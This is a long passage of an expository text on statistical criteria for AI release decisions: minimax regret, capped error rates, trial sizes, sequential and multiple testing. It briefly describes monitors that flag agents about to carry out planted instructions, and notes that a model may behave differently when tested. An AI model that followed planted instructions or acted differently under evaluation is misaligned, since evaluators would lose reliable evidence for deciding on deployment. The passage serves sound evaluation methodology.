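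An evaluator who uses minimax regret also acts as if they had a prior probability of danger, but that prior depends on whether they have a test. Without one, it is 1/101, the probability at which deploying and holding are equally good. With one, it is about 15%, the prior at which deploying and holding are equally good after a clean result. Critics can fairly object that these numbers are not beliefs about the system, because buying a test that nobody has run yet cannot make the system more dangerous. A defender would agree, but answer that the criterion is meant only to limit how far a decision can fall short of the best one.

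### How good a test has to be

Many evaluators cannot deploy a system with a probability of 17%. A regulator, for example, would find it hard to explain letting a random draw decide whether a model went to hospitals. If the decision has to be all or nothing, the largest regret is 1 for always holding and 5 for following the test, so the evaluator holds every system and the test is worthless. Following the test becomes better only when the miss rate is below 1%, because 100 times the miss rate must be less than 1.

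The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10% and varies the miss rate. "Partial deployment" means deploying with some probability or, where possible, to a share of users.

| Miss rate | Share deployed after a clean result | Largest regret with partial deployment | Largest regret if all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% (no result to wait for) | 0.990 | 1 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.847 | 1 |
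| 2% | 34% | 0.690 | 1 |
| 1% | 53% | 0.526 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 71% | 0.357 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With partial deployment, every improvement in the miss rate down to 0.1% is worth something. At 0.1%, the evaluator already deploys after every clean result, and the largest regret comes from the 10% of safe systems that the test flags. Lowering the miss rate further then brings practically nothing until the false-alarm rate falls too. (Strictly, an evaluator with a perfect miss rate could deploy one flagged system in a thousand, which lowers the largest regret from 0.1 to 0.0999.)

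At the original error rates, by contrast, reducing misses takes priority over reducing false alarms. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 4% lowers the largest regret by 0.031 with partial deployment, while removing every false alarm lowers it by only 0.014. An evaluator with money for one improvement should spend it on reducing misses until the two regrets are equal without holding back any clean systems.

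Changing the trigger can achieve much of this without spending more of the budget. If the test reports a score and fits the bell-curve model of the previous section, the evaluator can lower the trigger until 100 times the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. The test then flags 39% of safe systems and misses 0.39% of dangerous ones. The largest regret is 0.39, less than half that of the original trigger with partial deployment, and the evaluator does not need to randomise. At a prior of 5%, the trigger that minimises expected loss is more lenient and flags 19% of safe systems.

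When the decision is all or nothing, some repeat runs of the test help more than others. The figures below assume that errors are independent between runs and that the evaluator picks the best trigger for each number of runs.

| Number of runs | Best rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always hold | 1 |
| 2 | Hold if either run flags the system | 0.25 |
| 3 | Ignore the third run | 0.25 |
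| 4 | Hold if at least two runs flag the system | 0.052 |

One run is worth nothing and two are worth 0.75 units. If each run costs 0.1 units, two runs and four runs are about equally good, with the largest regret plus the cost of the runs totaling 0.450 and 0.452. Three runs would total 0.55, although that plan is best under expected loss at the same cost per run and a prior of 5%. An evaluator who assessed only the first run and stopped because it was worthless would miss the benefit of the second.

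### When partial deployment can stand in for randomising

Releasing a system to 17% of its users has the same average regret as a 17% chance of releasing it to everyone, if harm and benefit are both proportional to the number of users. They roughly are for medical advice, for example, where each conversation harms or helps one person. Releasing the system to 17% of users then causes about 17% of the harm if it is dangerous, or provides about 17% of the benefit if it is safe.

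Proportionality fails when a small release is enough to cause all the harm. If any group of users is likely to include someone who will use the model to grow a virus, releasing it to 17% of users could cause nearly the full 100 units of harm. The average regret from releasing a dangerous system after a clean result would then be close to 5 whatever share of users received it, so the all-or-nothing column would apply again. Publishing a model's weights creates the same problem, because anyone who downloads them can copy them. Random deployment would still have the right average in these cases, but an unlucky draw would expose everyone to the danger.

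Hu and colleagues analyze the same trade-off within a company. Headquarters caps a manager's spending without knowing how good the project is or how much the manager likes running large projects. The company forgoes up to α dollars of profit for each dollar withheld if the cap is too low, and loses up to β dollars for each dollar overspent if it is too high. Setting the cap at α / (α + β) of the available budget minimizes the maximum regret by making the two worst cases equal. With α = 1 and β = 100, the cap is 1/101 of the budget, which matches the deployment share in the example without a test.

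Average regret is the same for releasing to a fraction of users as for releasing to everyone with that probability, although the first spreads the loss and the second concentrates it. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) instead minimises the average of a transformed regret, such as its square, so that doubling a regret more than doubles its weight. Partial treatment is then better than an all-or-nothing rule even in standard problems, and the share treated depends on the strength of the evidence. In the one-test example, minimising the largest average squared regret would mean deploying to about 4% of users after a clean result instead of 17%. An evaluator who thinks losing 100 units at once is worse than losing 1 unit a hundred times should prefer the smaller release.

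Manski applied partial treatment to medicines in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*. Under his proposal, regulators would permit limited marketing of a new drug while long clinical trials continue, allow more as evidence of health benefits accumulates, and make a definitive decision once they have enough. A staged release of an AI system could work the same way. If the evaluator in the example solved the problem again at each stage, the share would be about 1% before testing, 17% after one clean run and 94% after two, again assuming independent errors. The rise from 17% to 94% depends on that assumption, because the share should stay at 17% if the second run always gave the same result as the first.

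### Choosing the size of a trial

Minimax regret can also set the size of a single expensive test. Researchers usually choose a trial's size by its statistical power. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, proposed choosing it by near-optimality instead. A treatment rule is near-optimal if its average outcome is within a chosen distance of the best possible outcome in every state, or equivalently, if its largest regret is at most that distance.

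In this setting, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm from that mistake. When two treatments are almost equally good, doctors will often pick the wrong one, but the mistake does little harm. When one is much better, picking the wrong one would do great harm, but doctors will rarely do so after a trial. Regret is largest when the difference between the treatments is moderate.

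Their follow-up, *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), revisits a melanoma trial that compared surgery to remove lymph nodes with ultrasound monitoring. The trial's investigators estimated that 1,925 patients would give them an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival. They assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to monitoring. By accepting a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference, they in effect accepted a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085.

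The reanalysis finds that 244 patients in each group, or 488 in total, would be enough to keep the regret within 0.0085 in every state. That is about a quarter of the number enrolled. The calculation assumes that doctors will choose whichever treatment had the better average outcome in the trial, even if the difference is not statistically significant. It also counts chronic swelling, a side effect of surgery that patients valued as a loss of about a fifth of their welfare. On a normal approximation, regret is highest when the treatments differ by a little under 4 points, and doctors then choose the wrong one about 23% of the time.

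Much of the saving comes from dropping the conventional error rates of 5% for false alarms and 10% to 20% for misses. Under near-optimality, the two errors are weighted only by the harm they cause. This would not save money on every safety test, because the harms can be very unequal, as they are at L = 100. There, an evaluator who follows a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate has a largest regret of 20, far worse than holding everything. Reducing the largest regret to 0.1 requires a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 0.1%. With bell-curve scores, that takes about three times as many independent runs as the conventional test. A test sized by regret can therefore be either smaller or much larger than a conventional one, depending mainly on L.

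*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice* also limits its advice to trials that help doctors choose between treatments already in use. It notes that designers of drug approval trials may have to account for legal constraints and the incentives of the companies running the trials. A safety test before release resembles a drug approval trial in this respect.

### Weighting the two errors differently

Ordinary minimax regret gives regret the same weight whichever mistake caused it. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, lets the planner weight regret from the two kinds of mistake differently. The planner chooses between a familiar treatment and an innovation known only from a limited sample. Type I regret comes from adopting an innovation that is worse, and type II regret from rejecting one that is better. If the innovation is deploying a new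 AI system and the familiar treatment is holding it back, a missed danger causes type I regret and a false alarm causes type II regret.

In the one-test example, a weight of 2 on misses has the same effect as doubling L to 200: the share deployed after a clean result falls from 17% to 9%. But L measures how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, while the weight measures how much more the planner minds causing harm by acting than forgoing a benefit by waiting. An evaluator who has already included that attitude in judging how bad a miss is should not add a weight as well, because that would count it twice.

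Tetenov also uses regret to judge conventional hypothesis tests. Suppose the error in the estimated benefit of deploying is normally distributed, and a regulator approves deployment only if the estimate is significantly above zero at the 5% level. The largest regret from wrongly deploying is then about 0.0082 standard errors, and the largest from wrongly holding is about 0.84. The two are equal only after multiplying the regret from wrongly deploying by about 102. A regulator who demands 5% significance therefore acts as though a harm caused were about a hundred times as bad as an equal benefit forgone, perhaps without having chosen that weight.

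### A safety budget chosen by worst regret

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to AI safety spending. The paper concerns research rather than tests, but its regulator similarly must decide how much to spend on safety before knowing how well the spending works.

In the model, an AI lab divides its computing among research that makes its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. Without intervention, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months, the lab's models advance from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts, and the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75%. A regulator fixes the shares in advance, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received in those months, and no capability can be delayed beyond a set length of time.

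Gan lists 13 possible "technologies", which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. They also differ in whether safety work makes models more capable as a side effect, which Gan calls spillover. The regulator chooses as follows:

1. For each of 11,804 ways of dividing the computing, the regulator calculates the probability of catastrophe under each of the 13 technologies.
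2. For each technology, the regulator finds the lowest probability among the divisions that stay within both limits. This is what someone who knew the technology could achieve.
3. The regret of a division is its probability of catastrophe minus that lowest probability.
4. Among the divisions that stay within the limits under all 13 technologies, the regulator picks the one whose largest regret is smallest.

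If customers can use all the computing that capability research frees at the end, the chosen division keeps capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5% and leaves customers 35.5%. Its largest regret is 5.90 percentage points. Its regret is zero to two decimal places in the ten technologies without spillover. The regret comes from the three with spillover, where safety work speeds up capability research, so a given safety share takes less from customers. A regulator who knew the technology had spillover could choose more safety research.

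The value of information therefore varies widely in the model. Learning for free and with certainty whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. The same is true in the one-test example once the miss rate is down to 0.1%, because under minimax regret information has value only if it lowers the largest regret. Gan's model doesn't include imperfect tests or a price for information, so it can't be used to work out how much to spend on learning about spillover.

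A division can have low regret and still be unsafe. If danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the chosen division leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe but has a regret of zero, because no other division on the list does better within the budget. Gan also warns that differences in probability shrink as the probability approaches 100%, so measuring regret in terms of the underlying hazard could rank the divisions differently. The catastrophe probabilities are also assumptions.

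### Options nobody would choose

A long-standing objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer in the one-test example could also release the system much more widely than planned. A wide release gains 5 units if the system is safe and loses 1,000 more than holding if it is dangerous. The best choice for a safe system is now 5 units better than before, so every other option's regret in that state rises by 5. The table covers only all-or-nothing decisions.

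| Option | Largest regret with the original options | Largest regret with a wide release added |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 6 |
| Deploy as planned if the test is clean | 5 | 5.1 |
| Always deploy as planned | 100 | 100 |
| Release widely if the test is clean | – | 50 |
| Always release widely | – | 1,000 |

Previously, the best rule was to hold everything and skip the test. Now it is to buy the test and deploy as planned after a clean result, although neither the planned deployment nor the test has changed. Expected loss and minimax loss don't have this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the losses from the others.

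A defender of minimax regret can reasonably reply that holding a safe system forgoes the wide release, when that release is a real opportunity. But counting forgone options also gives a developer a reason to propose extravagant ones to make holding look worse. An evaluator who uses minimax regret should settle which options are realistic before calculating any regrets.

### Which states to admit

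Both worst-case criteria also depend on which states the evaluator considers possible. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds a third state, in which deploying the system causes 10,000 units more loss than holding it, and the test's error rates stay the same. With partial deployment, an evaluator using minimax regret now deploys after only 0.2% of clean results, and the value of the test falls from 0.143 to about 0.002. The new state has this effect however improbable it is. If an evaluator minimising expected loss gave it a one-in-a-million chance, it would add only 0.01 units to the expected loss of always deploying.

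Even minimax loss is cautious only for some lists of states. Suppose the system might be needed to stop a cyberattack, and in that state holding it loses 200 units while deploying it loses nothing. The worst loss from always holding is now 200 and the worst from always deploying is still 101, so an evaluator using minimax loss to choose between those two would deploy. People who defend minimax loss as a precaution have usually already decided which action is dangerous.

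These criteria avoid probabilities for the states on the list, but they treat every state left off it as impossible, so the list, like a prior, reflects a judgment about which states can occur. Dominitz and Manski warn against assuming more than the evidence supports, which leaves out real possibilities, and against ignoring credible information, which admits almost anything. They concede that asking for a "realistic" list leaves open what counts as realistic. For applied work, they recommend starting with very weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or the reverse, to see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

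Their main subject is missing data, and they are sceptical that current AI methods will do better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill the gaps. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help if part of the population never appears in it. Their example is an election poll with a response rate below 1.4%. If nonrespondents were like respondents, support for Donald Trump was 54.4%. Without that assumption, the range of possible values for his support is more than 98 percentage points wide.

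The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a test covers 80% of the ways people will use a model, and the model never fails in a very large number of runs. With no assumption about the other 20%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. If the evaluator can defend assuming that untested uses fail at most 1 percentage point more often than tested ones, the upper limit drops to 0.2%. More runs on the tested uses would not lower either limit, so the money should go to testing the missing uses or to gathering evidence for the assumption.

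## Fixing acceptable error rates in advance

The third approach is the closest to ordinary statistical practice. The evaluator sets the highest rate it will accept for one kind of error, then makes the other kind as rare as the budget allows. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for any cap on one error rate, the other is lowest when the evaluator compares the result's likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold. An evaluator who minimises expected loss uses the same kind of rule, but sets the threshold from the prior and L instead of from a cap.

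Suppose the test in the one-test example produces a score that fits the bell-curve model. If the evaluator caps the miss rate at 1%, the best trigger flags 27% of safe systems. Under the same cap, averaging the scores from two independent runs lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.5%, and averaging three lowers it to 0.3%. An evaluator who also wants false alarms below 5% would therefore buy two runs.

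Testers can cap either the false alarm rate or the miss rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's internal activity and raise an alarm when an AI agent seems about to do something harmful. It caps false alarms and maximises detection, because each alarm may interrupt a user or take up a reviewer's time. In a release decision, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, so the natural choice is to cap the miss rate.

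### The case for a cap

A committee can cap the miss rate without estimating the prior probability that a system is dangerous or how bad a catastrophe would be. If the miss rate really is 1%, the tests clear on average one of every hundred dangerous systems, whether such systems are common or rare. Members who disagree about the prior can therefore still agree on the cap, and they don't have to state publicly how many deaths would be as bad as a month's delay.

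Outsiders can also check a cap. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI for stating that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what results would change it. A developer who publishes the cap, the number of trials and the trigger before testing has said which results would change its conclusion. Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering all three in advance. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register for human-uplift trials, so that reviewers can see the plan while dangerous methods stay hidden from the public.

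Checking that a test meets its error cap is harder than checking that the cap was set in advance. Gao calculates that an evaluator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%. In one of Gao's experiments, monitors had to predict whether an agent that had just read planted instructions would carry them out. Two monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20%. Another, set for 5%, detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, although it scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with unsafe attempts and considers the result insufficiently supported.

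To show with 95% confidence that a test misses at most 5% of dangerous systems, evaluators need to run it on 59 dangerous systems and have it flag them all. A cap of 1% requires 299, and no evaluator has that many dangerous AI systems. Evaluators can instead define a dangerous system as one whose failure rate is above some limit, then calculate how often a system at that limit would pass the test.

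### The loss ratio behind a cap

Raiffa and Schlaifer pointed out that every decision under uncertainty relies on a prior and on costs, whether or not they are stated. This applies to caps too. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) makes the same point about the prior assumptions in conventional safety testing. If a test's score distribution is known, anyone can work out what a cap assumes. A trigger minimises expected loss when the likelihood ratio at the trigger score equals 1 / (L × prior odds), so each trigger corresponds to one value of L × prior odds.

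The next table does this for the 1% cap on misses and a prior of 5%. Its last column shows the miss rate an evaluator with L = 100 would choose for the same test.

| Runs | False-alarm rate under the 1% cap | L at which the cap is the best choice | Best miss rate if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 237 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 55 | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 6.6 | 0.21% |

An evaluator who keeps the cap on misses at 1% while the test improves acts as though the cost of a miss had fallen from 237 times that of a false alarm to less than 7 times, even though the danger has not changed. If this ratio, L, were fixed at 100, the evaluator would use some of the improvement to reduce misses, tightening the cap from 2.1% to 0.21%.

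Even researchers who say misses matter more can choose caps that give misses little extra weight. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. They recommend uplift trials with a 5% significance level and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would worry a safety expert, such as a fivefold improvement. This standard is stricter than that of most existing studies, but it caps both error rates at 5%. In the bell-curve model, equal error rates imply that L × prior odds is 1, so at a prior of 5% the design is appropriate if a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm. An evaluator with L = 100 should choose this design only if the prior is about 1%.

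Calculating how much worse a cap implies a miss is than a false alarm is easy and can expose a bad cap, even if, as a defender of caps could point out, it doesn't make people agree on that ratio or on how likely danger is. Suppose a regulator considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, but finds that its cap implies a ratio of 6.6 when the probability of danger is 5%. The regulator then has a reason to change the cap or to explain why danger is much less likely than 5%.

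### What a clean result shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that *n* trials are all clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Kaur's figures for this probability show how quickly a clean result loses its force as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
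| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The first column matches AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and the second matches the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed. A system that fails on one request in a thousand would complete AdvBench without a failure more often than not.

A run of trials with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, *p*. For 520 trials, setting (1 − *p*)^520 equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of 520 clean trials would be less than 5%, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.57%. For 2,100 clean trials, the bound is 0.14%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound.

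This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%. Reading it that way in effect assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the test. How reassuring the bound is also depends on how often people will use the system. If it receives a million such requests, a failure rate of 0.57% means 5,700 failures.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (presented at ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the bound into a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the system shows the capability at or above a threshold rate. The evaluator concludes that the capability is absent, meaning rarer than the threshold, only if a system at the threshold would be unlikely to produce as few successes as the trials did. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few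 trials to support the accompanying claims.

If the evaluator requires every trial to be clean and caps the miss rate at 5%, the test needs 299 trials for a threshold of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The same calculation applies to testing self-driving cars. Morton and colleagues cite estimates that people drive about 100 million miles between fatal crashes, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 300 million miles without a fatality.

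The zero-failure rule needs relatively few trials because it doesn't limit false alarms. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so the rule holds back 78% of such systems. It also holds back 26% of systems that fail 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who counts the 0.5% system as safe does better with about 1,940 trials and a rule that allows up to 12 failures. This keeps the miss rate at 5% and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 18%, but requires six and a half times as many trials.

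### How many clean trials justify deployment

Kaur combines a fixed failure rate with a stated prior and loss ratio, and uses the 1/L rule derived earlier to set the number of trials. With L = 100 and even prior odds, a clean result must be 100 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Kaur defines the dangerous system as failing a fraction *p* of trials and the safe system as failing half as often. Each clean trial therefore multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2), and there must be enough trials to bring those odds down to 1/100. The second column below gives Kaur's results, and the third repeats the calculation for a prior of 5%.

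| Failure rate of the dangerous system | Clean trials needed, prior of 50% | Clean trials needed, prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 330 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 3,319 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 33,213 |

Kaur concludes that current test suites are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones. The second claim is sound if the assumptions hold, but the first is too generous. A system that fails half as often as the dangerous one would get through 915 trials without a failure only about 1% of the time, and the same is true at the other two floors. An evaluator who required a clean result would therefore hold about 99% of the systems classed as safe in the calculation. If the evaluator also used results with some failures, reaching 100-to-1 evidence for such a system would take roughly 3,000 trials on average when the dangerous one fails 1% of the time. The floor of 915 is therefore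 realistic only for systems that almost never fail.

The calculation also gives a boundary beyond which clean results cannot justify deployment at any affordable size. If *N* is the largest number of trials the evaluator can run and *τ* is the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach, the lowest failure rate that testing can address is approximately

−ln *τ* / (*N* × 0.5),

where 0.5 is the assumed improvement of the safe system over the dangerous one. With 100,000 trials and *τ* = 1/100, this is about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. For a danger that shows itself more rarely than that, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the question set and to rely on other evidence.

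A more sensitive grader can move a danger back across the boundary, because counting borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate. In the driving example, police-reported crashes happen about once every 530,000 miles, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 1.6 million miles without one, instead of 300 million. The shorter test helps only if the frequent event predicts the rare one.

All of these numbers depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed from sparse published estimates, and nobody has measured the rates for the most dangerous categories. Kaur says the percentages could change and does not claim that any particular weapons danger lies below the boundary. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983, so a reader can check it with a calculator, but the assumption that the trials are independent is harder to check.

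### Why some trials count for less

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add less information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count for about 153, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model of the clusters, but both point in the same direction.

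Repeated answers to one prompt raise a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes sampling the same prompts many times, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later attempt. This measures how reliable the model is on those prompts, but even a thousand answers to one prompt provide little evidence about the next prompt. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows how the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer can be confused with the share of answers that are harmful. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a harmful answer, which supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, which is needed to estimate how often users would receive one.

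Developers' reports of zero successes have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one such claim from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, and the model failed a task only if all 30 attempts at it failed. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these counts can be put directly into (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a reported 0% with no denominator may be a rounded figure. The paper covers only selected claims, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

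Even perfectly independent trials provide no evidence about inputs that differ from those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble determined attackers' prompts, which matter more for catastrophic harm.

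Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that finitely many tests of a model's outputs cannot in general certify that the model follows a rule on every possible input, because it could make all its errors on a small set of untested inputs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on a model's capabilities. The 0.57% bound applies to these prompts and this amount of effort, and a more skilled tester might get a higher failure rate from the same model.

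### Better tests instead of longer ones

Skilled testing can provide much more evidence per trial. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign elicits harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to find nothing if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. A fixed question set used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. The campaign is the better buy if it costs less than running and grading those prompts.

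With prior odds of 1 to 1, three independent clean campaigns give odds of 729 to 1 in favor of safety, enough to justify deployment at L = 100. A safe system would pass all three campaigns 73% of the time, but would pass the 9,204 prompts otherwise needed only 1% of the time.

A high success rate alone does not make a campaign useful. If it elicits harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of safe ones, five clean campaigns give odds of less than 8 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one campaign of the better kind. The evaluator has to know both rates. It can estimate the first by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, though this will overstate the test's power if the model under evaluation behaves differently when tested. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

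Testers can also miscount campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start over without the first tester's notes.

### Stopping early

An evaluator who fixes error rates in advance must also fix the rule for when testing stops. Suppose "dangerous" means a failure rate of 1%. A test that requires 299 trials without a failure will miss a dangerous system 5% of the time, and so will a test that allows one failure in 473 trials. If the evaluator accepts a system that passes either test, the miss rate rises to 7.6%. Letting the developer restart the count after every failure raises the miss rate further, because a system that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. A registered plan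 should therefore state the stopping rule and require the developer to report every trial.

A sequential test includes a rule for when to stop. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio. The evaluator deploys if the ratio falls below a lower limit, withholds deployment if it rises above an upper limit, and otherwise runs another trial. For error rates of about 5% for misses and 10% for false alarms, the limits are 1/18 and 9.5, the same as the likelihood ratios for a clean result and a flag in the one-test example.

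Suppose the dangerous system fails 1% of the time and the safe one 0.1%. Each clean trial lowers the likelihood ratio by about 0.9%, and each failure multiplies it by 10. The test then works as follows:

- With no failures, the ratio reaches 1/18 after 320 trials and the evaluator deploys.
- A failure in the first six trials, or a second failure within the first 262, takes the ratio above 9.5 and the evaluator holds.
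- With a single later failure, the test continues to 575 trials before the evaluator deploys.

A fixed plan with similar error rates always needs 473 trials. About 73% of safe systems finish the sequential test in 320 trials, about a third fewer, but some, by chance, need more than 473. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. An evaluator can spend the savings on other tests only if it has not already paid for the full number of trials, and it has to keep enough in reserve for the long runs.

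Evaluators whose access may end without warning need a guarantee that holds whenever they stop. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops confidence intervals with this property. *CELEUS* (2026) combines such intervals with predictions from cheaper models and an adaptive choice of questions, to reduce the number of answers that need full grading. Intervals that remain valid at any stopping point are generally wider than those planned for a known number of trials.

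### Testing for many dangers at once

The chance of at least one error grows as an evaluator adds tests. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of safe ten-step tasks if the errors are independent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) describes in a general form. To keep the chance of any false rejection across *M* tests below 5%, the evaluator runs each test at a significance level of 5%/*M*.

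Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this correction to claims that several capabilities are absent. They also derive a less strict correction, based on the work of R. J. Simes, that uses the whole ranking of the results. Their null hypothesis is that the capability is present, so each false rejection is a miss, and a stricter significance level requires more clean trials. The next table uses a 1% threshold and the zero-failure rule.

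| Capabilities tested | Clean trials for each | Total | Cost of adding the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 368 | 736 | 437 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 | 627 |
| 11 | 537 | 5,907 | 627 |

Adding the eleventh capability requires more than twice as many trials as the first did. It needs 537 trials of its own, and each of the other ten needs nine more to meet the stricter level.

The evaluator needs this correction only if it will make a separate claim about each capability. If it will make a single decision, deploying only when every test is clean, a system that is dangerous in one way must still pass the test for that danger, so the chance of deploying it is at most 5% without any correction. But false alarms accumulate across tests. Ten independent tests that each flag 10% of safe systems would together hold back 65% of them. Reducing that to about 10% requires lowering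 each test's false-alarm rate to 1%. In the bell-curve model, that takes 84% more runs of every test to keep the miss rate at 5%.

The number of trials needed to add tests also depends on how much the tests overlap. Wu and colleagues consider an evaluator who wants to estimate a model's failure rate in each of several settings to within the same margin. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of settings, even if the evaluator only wants to know the worst rate. If the settings overlap enough, one mixed sample can serve all of them, and the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. An evaluator who wants to cover many uses of a model should therefore look for prompts that are relevant to several uses before creating a separate test for each.

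In uplift trials, the Bonferroni correction can work against safety. The usual null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift, so the correction reduces false alarms but, for a fixed number of participants, increases misses. If a trial was designed with 5% error rates for a single outcome, correcting for ten outcomes would make it miss about 24% of real effects of the planned size. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. When a result is not significant, they advise testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

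## How the criteria divide the same budget

An evaluator can use any of the three approaches to divide money between tests for different dangers. The approaches lead to quite different answers in the example below, which uses invented numbers and is simple enough to solve by hand.

Suppose an evaluator has ten units of testing to divide between hazards A and B. Hazard A might be an AI helping someone grow a virus, which is improbable but terrible if missed. Hazard B might be an AI helping with ordinary fraud, which is common and much less harmful.

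| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a miss** | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Prior** | 1% | 50% |

The other 49% of systems have neither hazard, and none has both. The miss rate for an untested hazard is 100%, and each unit of testing multiplies it by 1/e, or about 0.37, so five units reduce it to 0.67%. The evaluator deploys the system after a clean result and ignores false alarms. The example needs this deployment rule because an evaluator who could hold safe systems without penalty would hold every system.

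### Three ways to split ten units

Let *a* be the number of units spent on A, which leaves 10 − *a* for B. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 × e^(−*a*) + 0.5 × 10 × e^(−(10 − *a*)).

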